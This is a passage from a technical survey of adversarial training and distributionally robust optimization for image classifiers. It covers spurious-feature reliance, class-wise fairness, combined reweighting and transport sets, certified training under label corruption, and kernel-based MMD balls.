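In an $\ell_\infty$ attack, by contrast, the adversary can change every feature by $\epsilon$ at once. The relevant norm is the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 for both models. But if $s = 3x$, the weights $(0,\tfrac13)$ also fit the data and reduce the norm to a third. Adversarial training against $\ell_\infty$ attacks should therefore favour spurious features when they vary on a larger scale than the core ones. Moayeri and colleagues confirmed both patterns numerically in a model with two core and three spurious features.

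They then tested 20 ImageNet networks, trained against $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ attacks of five strengths each, along with ordinary networks of the same two architectures. In one test, they measured how much accuracy fell when they pasted objects onto backgrounds from a random class instead of the same class. Nine of the ten networks trained against $\ell_2$ attacks had a larger drop than the ordinary networks, but only five of the ten trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks did. The relative drop was 18.9% for a ResNet50 trained with the strongest $\ell_2$ attack and 9.7% for the ordinary version.

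Moayeri and colleagues found similar results on Waterbirds, the dataset of birds on matching and mismatched backgrounds, when they froze each network and trained only a new final layer. The accuracy gap between the majority and minority groups was larger than the ordinary network's in all ten $\ell_2$ cases and in six of the ten $\ell_\infty$ cases. The evidence of harm is therefore strong for $\ell_2$ training and mixed for $\ell_\infty$ training, which is more common on RobustBench's main leaderboards.

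A third comparison tested ImageNet classifiers on ImageNet-C, which adds blur, noise and other corruptions but leaves objects in their usual surroundings, and on ObjectNet, which shows household objects against unusual backgrounds and from unusual angles. Adversarially trained networks are less accurate to begin with, so Moayeri and colleagues divided each network's accuracy on the new images by its accuracy on ImageNet. The ratio was roughly constant across networks on ImageNet-C, but on ObjectNet it was lower for adversarially trained networks. This supports the theory, but the correction is imperfect because an ordinary network with equally low ImageNet accuracy might also have a lower ratio on ObjectNet, and the comparison includes no such networks.

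Conversely, relying on a shortcut can make a model more robust to perturbations, as long as the shortcut keeps working. In an experiment with CIFAR-10 images tinted so that the colour partly predicted the class, networks trained on more strongly correlated data were more accurate on unperturbed test images, and their advantage was even larger under attack. The test images kept the same correlation as the training data, so the networks could still rely on the tint.

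### Unequal accuracy across classes

Adversarial training can also reduce accuracy much more on some parts of the data than on others. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10, where all classes are equally common. The table gives error rates in percent, with attacks of size 8/255.

| Images and training | Cat | Dog | Car | Ship |
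|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, ordinary training | 11.3 | 10.0 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| Unaltered, adversarial training | 34.8 | 26.9 | 6.1 | 6.4 |
| Attacked, ordinary training | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Attacked, adversarial training | 82.7 | 66.4 | 34.3 | 40.8 |

Adversarial training protected 66% of car images from the attack but only 17% of cat images, and it raised the error rate on unaltered cat images by 23.5 percentage points. Whether it made the network less fair depends on whether one compares the differences or the ratios between error rates. Xu and colleagues conclude that adversarial training creates a disparity that hardly exists in ordinary networks, and the gap between cats and cars did grow, from 9.5 to 28.7 points. But the ordinary network already made about six times as many errors on cats as on cars, and this ratio fell slightly after adversarial training, which roughly tripled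 both error rates.

Their theoretical example is harder to dismiss this way, because accuracy on one class actually rises. Both classes have Gaussian distributions, but one is more spread out and so harder to classify. The best boundary for unaltered data lies closer to the compact class. An attack effectively moves the two centres towards the midpoint, and the best boundary also moves towards the midpoint, closer to the harder class.

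In their illustration, the easier class is centred at $(-2,-2)$ with variance 1 and the harder one at $(2,2)$ with variance 2, and the adversary can change each coordinate by up to 0.5. By direct calculation, the best ordinary linear classifier has an error rate of 0.76% on the easier class and 1.12% on the harder one. The best classifier under attack has error rates of 0.50% and 1.48% on unaltered data. The average barely changes, so the harder class loses accuracy mainly because the easier class gains it. However, the effect is far smaller than the one for cats, and all four listed CIFAR-10 classes got worse.

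*Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* finds that accuracy differs between classes across many datasets, architectures and optimizers, and attributes this partly to some classes having similar features.

 
This 2020 study also tried adjusting the weight of each class during training, which lowered overall accuracy or robustness.

Later methods treat the classes as groups and apply DRO to their losses under attack. Let $R_k(\theta)$ be the average loss on class $k$ under the pointwise adversary. Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, minimize

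$$\max_{q}\sum_k q_kR_k(\theta),$$

where $q$ ranges over a χ² ball around the original class proportions. Related methods use a Kullback-Leibler ball, CVaR or simply the worst class. For small balls, the earlier formula for categories applies to the class losses too, so training needs no separate search for the weights. This objective covers an attacker who first picks a vulnerable class and then perturbs its images. That attacker has a lot to gain, since the adversarially trained network that Zhi and colleagues use as an example classifies 71.9% of attacked ships correctly but only 21.2% of attacked cats.

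An alternative to reweighting is to adjust the strength of the attack for each class. *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) takes this approach and reports worst-class accuracy 5–10% higher than other methods. It argues that an earlier reweighting method, proposed by Xu and colleagues, lowers accuracy too much on the classes that were doing well.

### Reweighting and moving with one budget

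Class-based methods cover only shifts between classes, whereas Blanchet and colleagues let the adversary move and reweight individual examples. They give each data point a weight, initially 1, and define a transport cost that depends on its position and weight. The result is a Wasserstein ball if the cost of changing a weight is infinite, and an f-divergence ball if the cost of moving a point is infinite. When both costs are finite, the adversary can combine the two kinds of change.

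Birrell and Ebrahimi (2023), in *Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences*, describe the same idea as two steps. The adversary first reweights $P$ to get an intermediate distribution $\eta$, then moves the probability to get $Q$. The distance between $P$ and $Q$ is the lowest total cost:

$$D^c(Q\|P)=\inf_\eta\big\{D(\eta\|P)+W_c(\eta,Q)\big\}.$$

Choosing $\eta = P$ leaves only the transport cost, and choosing $\eta = Q$ leaves only the divergence. So $D^c$ is never larger than either, and a $D^c$ ball of radius $\rho$ contains both the transport ball and the divergence ball of that radius. A low worst-case loss over the combined ball therefore protects against each threat separately and against mixtures of the two that stay within radius $\rho$.

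For the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the worst-case loss is

$$\inf_{\lambda>0}\Big\{\lambda\rho+\lambda\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{\phi_\lambda(\theta;z_i)/\lambda}\Big)\Big\},$$

where $\phi_\lambda$ is the robust surrogate of Sinha and colleagues with transport penalty $\lambda$. The formula replaces their plain average of the surrogate with one that emphasizes high values. At the optimum, the weight of example $i$ is proportional to $e^{\phi_\lambda(\theta;z_i)/\lambda}$, so the adversary favours examples that have a high loss after perturbation.

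For classifier C, with squared distance as the transport cost and a budget of $\rho = 0.25$, an adversary that only moves examples raises the hinge loss from 0.30 to 0.57, and one that only reweights them raises it to 0.78. An adversary that does both raises it to 0.88, using about 0.18 of the budget to increase the share of the two misclassified examples from 20% to 47% and the remaining 0.07 to move them 0.38 farther in the wrong direction.

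The developer has to decide how heavily to penalize movement relative to reweighting, and there is no natural way to convert between changes in pixels and changes in probabilities. Birrell and Ebrahimi multiply the transport cost by a constant that they tune. Their theorems show that a very large constant gives almost pure reweighting, while a very small one, with the radius reduced in proportion, gives almost pure movement.

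The combined set also solves the problem with labels. Reweighting can change the class proportions, while an infinite label cost still prevents the adversary from mislabelling any example. In the outbreak example, the adversary can raise the share of sick patients to 30% and then alter each record slightly. Reweighting also puts a population with slightly different label proportions at a finite distance from the sample, as long as every class appears in the sample.

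Birrell and Ebrahimi added reweighting to three adversarial training methods and left the transport cost of each unchanged. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after they added reweighting.

| Method | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned penalty of Bui and colleagues | 48.4 → 48.6 | 81.7 → 80.3 | 41.9 → 43.8 | 73.5 → 70.5 |
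| TRADES | 49.1 → 51.8 | 80.8 → 80.8 | 46.7 → 49.9 | 68.1 → 67.1 |
| MART | 48.2 → 50.6 | 81.9 → 81.0 | 44.8 → 50.2 | 68.1 → 65.5 |

Accuracy under attack rose every time, and accuracy on unaltered images usually fell. Most of the figures before the addition come from the paper by Bui and colleagues rather than from new training runs, so small differences in training may account for part of the gain. The experiments show that reweighting helps against perturbations, but they measure only overall accuracy, so they don't test whether the models are more accurate on small subpopulations, which the set is also meant to protect.

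Birrell and Shen provide the first finite-sample guarantees for these combined sets. They bound the difference between the best worst-case loss on the sample and on the population, for classification only. Besides terms like those in their bound for transport balls, the probability of failure includes

$$\sum_y e^{-2n(p_y-p_0)^2},$$

where $p_y$ is the share of class $y$ and $p_0$ is a constant, which we can take to be below every $p_y$. The term is there because reweighting can't make up for a class that the sample barely contains. If the rarest class has a share of 2% and $p_0$ is 1%, that class adds 0.37 to the probability of failure with 5,000 examples, but only about 0.00005 with 50,000.

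For simple models, Blanchet and colleagues turn the worst-case problem into a finite convex program that standard software can solve. This works when the loss is a maximum of concave functions of the input, like the hinge loss of a linear classifier. Neural networks don't have losses of this form, so they still need gradient ascent.

### Sampling error and poisoned data

A set that combines the two kinds of change doesn't always protect against subpopulation shift. Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys (2023), in *Certified Robust Neural Networks*, use one because they want a training loss that bounds the test loss under attack, even when the training sample is small and partly corrupted.

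Their adversary starts from the training data and acts in two stages:

1. Move each example within a permitted region $\mathcal{N}$, such as a ball of radius $\epsilon$, and move up to a fraction $\alpha$ of the probability anywhere at all. Here $\alpha$ is the largest share of the training data that an attacker may have corrupted, not the size of a subpopulation.
2. Change the result $P'$ to any distribution $Q$ with $\mathrm{KL}(P'\|Q)\le r$, to allow for sampling error.

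With $\alpha = r = 0$, this is ordinary adversarial training. If the corruption and the test-time attack stay within the stated limits, the full objective exceeds the test loss for every $\theta$ at once with probability at least $1-e^{-rn+O(1)}$.

The second stage limits $\mathrm{KL}(P'\|Q)$, whereas the Kullback-Leibler balls in earlier sections limit $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$. When $Q$ drops part of the population, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ stays finite but $\mathrm{KL}(P'\|Q)$ is infinite, so reweighting in the second stage can never reduce the population to one small group. With $\alpha = 0$ and $r = 0.25$, the highest value in their experiments on sampling error, a group can grow from 20% of the data to at most 54%, or from 2% to at most 28%. The set therefore excludes test data consisting entirely of speakers with one rare accent.

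The certificate also has practical limits. Its constant doesn't depend on the number of parameters, which is an advantage over the bound of Sinha and colleagues, but it does depend on the size of the space of possible examples. That space is enormous for images, so the asymptotic result may be of little use for a dataset of 50,000 images. Computing the objective exactly requires finding the worst perturbation of each example and the highest loss anywhere in the space. Bennouna and colleagues approximate the first by gradient ascent and the second by the highest loss in the current batch, and both approximations can underestimate the loss. The training loss still stayed above the test loss with high probability in their experiments, but this is an empirical finding.

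The statistical part reduced overfitting. After 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, ordinary adversarial training had an error rate of 53.9% under attack, up from 46.8% at its best epoch. With $r > 0$, the final error rate was 49.6% and the best was 47.8%. Stopping ordinary adversarial training early gave a lower error rate, 46.9%, but Bennouna and colleagues argue that it is hard to know when to stop on smaller datasets.

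They also trained on a random quarter of the data with 10% of the labels flipped, and attacked the test images with small $\ell_2$ perturbations. The combined method's error rate was 36.6%, compared with 40.6% for adversarial training and 52.2% for ERM. For large networks, the extra step added less than 6% to the running time of adversarial training.

The success with flipped labels is somewhat surprising. To allow for corruption, the objective moves weight from the examples with the lowest loss to the one with the highest, which is likely to be a mislabelled image when the batch contains flipped labels. DORO does the opposite, because wrong labels made ordinary DRO unstable. Yet on unattacked images, the version of this objective that allows only for corruption had an error rate of 25.3%, against 28.8% for ERM. The two papers use different data and models, and neither compares the two approaches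 directly.

### A kernel distance

Staib and Jegelka replaced both measures in 2019 with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which depends on a kernel $k(z,z')$ that measures how similar two points are. With the Gaussian kernel, $k(z,z') = e^{-\|z-z'\|^2/(2\sigma^2)}$, the similarity is 1 for identical points and close to 0 for distant ones. The kernel defines a space of smooth functions $\mathcal{H}$, in which a function has a larger norm if it is larger or varies more quickly. The MMD between $P$ and $Q$ is the largest difference in average value that any function with norm at most 1 can have:

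$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)=\sup_{\|g\|_{\mathcal{H}}\le1}\big\{\mathbb{E}_P[g(Z)]-\mathbb{E}_Q[g(Z)]\big\}.$$

Moving probability a short distance gives a small MMD, just as it gives a small Wasserstein distance, but the MMD levels off as the probability moves farther. Suppose all the probability is at one point and $\sigma = 1$. Moving all of it by 0.1 gives an MMD of 0.1. Moving 7% of it by either 10 or 1,000 units also gives an MMD of 0.1. An MMD ball can therefore contain both slightly altered inputs and moderate changes in the shares of distant groups.

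An MMD ball cannot replace CVaR when the group is small. With a Gaussian kernel, the MMD between two distributions is at most $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$. If two groups are tightly clustered and far apart, raising the share of one from 2% to 100% gives an MMD of 1.39. A ball large enough to include that shift also includes almost every other distribution.

The main advantage is statistical. With probability $1-\delta$, the sample is within

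$$\frac{2}{\sqrt n}+\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

of the population, if the kernel never exceeds 1. For 60,000 examples and 95% confidence, the distance is 0.018, whether an example has two coordinates or two thousand. A small MMD ball can therefore contain the population even in high dimension.

The worst-case loss also has a simple upper bound. If the loss belongs to $\mathcal{H}$, the definition of the MMD implies that every $Q$ within a distance $\epsilon$ of $P$ satisfies

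$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta;Z)]\le\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;Z)]+\epsilon\,\|\ell(\theta;\cdot)\|_{\mathcal{H}}.$$

The bound holds at every radius, whereas the gradient formula for Wasserstein balls is accurate only for small ones. However, the norm of the loss is hard to find. Staib and Jegelka bound it for kernel ridge regression, where the model and the true function both belong to $\mathcal{H}$ and the loss is the square of their difference. They prove that the norm of a product of two functions is at most the product of their norms, if the norm of the product is taken with a Gaussian kernel narrower by a factor of $\sqrt2$. The resulting generalization bounds match the standard ones up to a small constant.

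Functions in the Gaussian kernel's space are infinitely smooth, so the space does not contain the 0–1 loss or the loss of a typical ReLU network. Smooth functions can approximate these losses, but as the approximation improves, their norm may grow without limit, and so may the bound.
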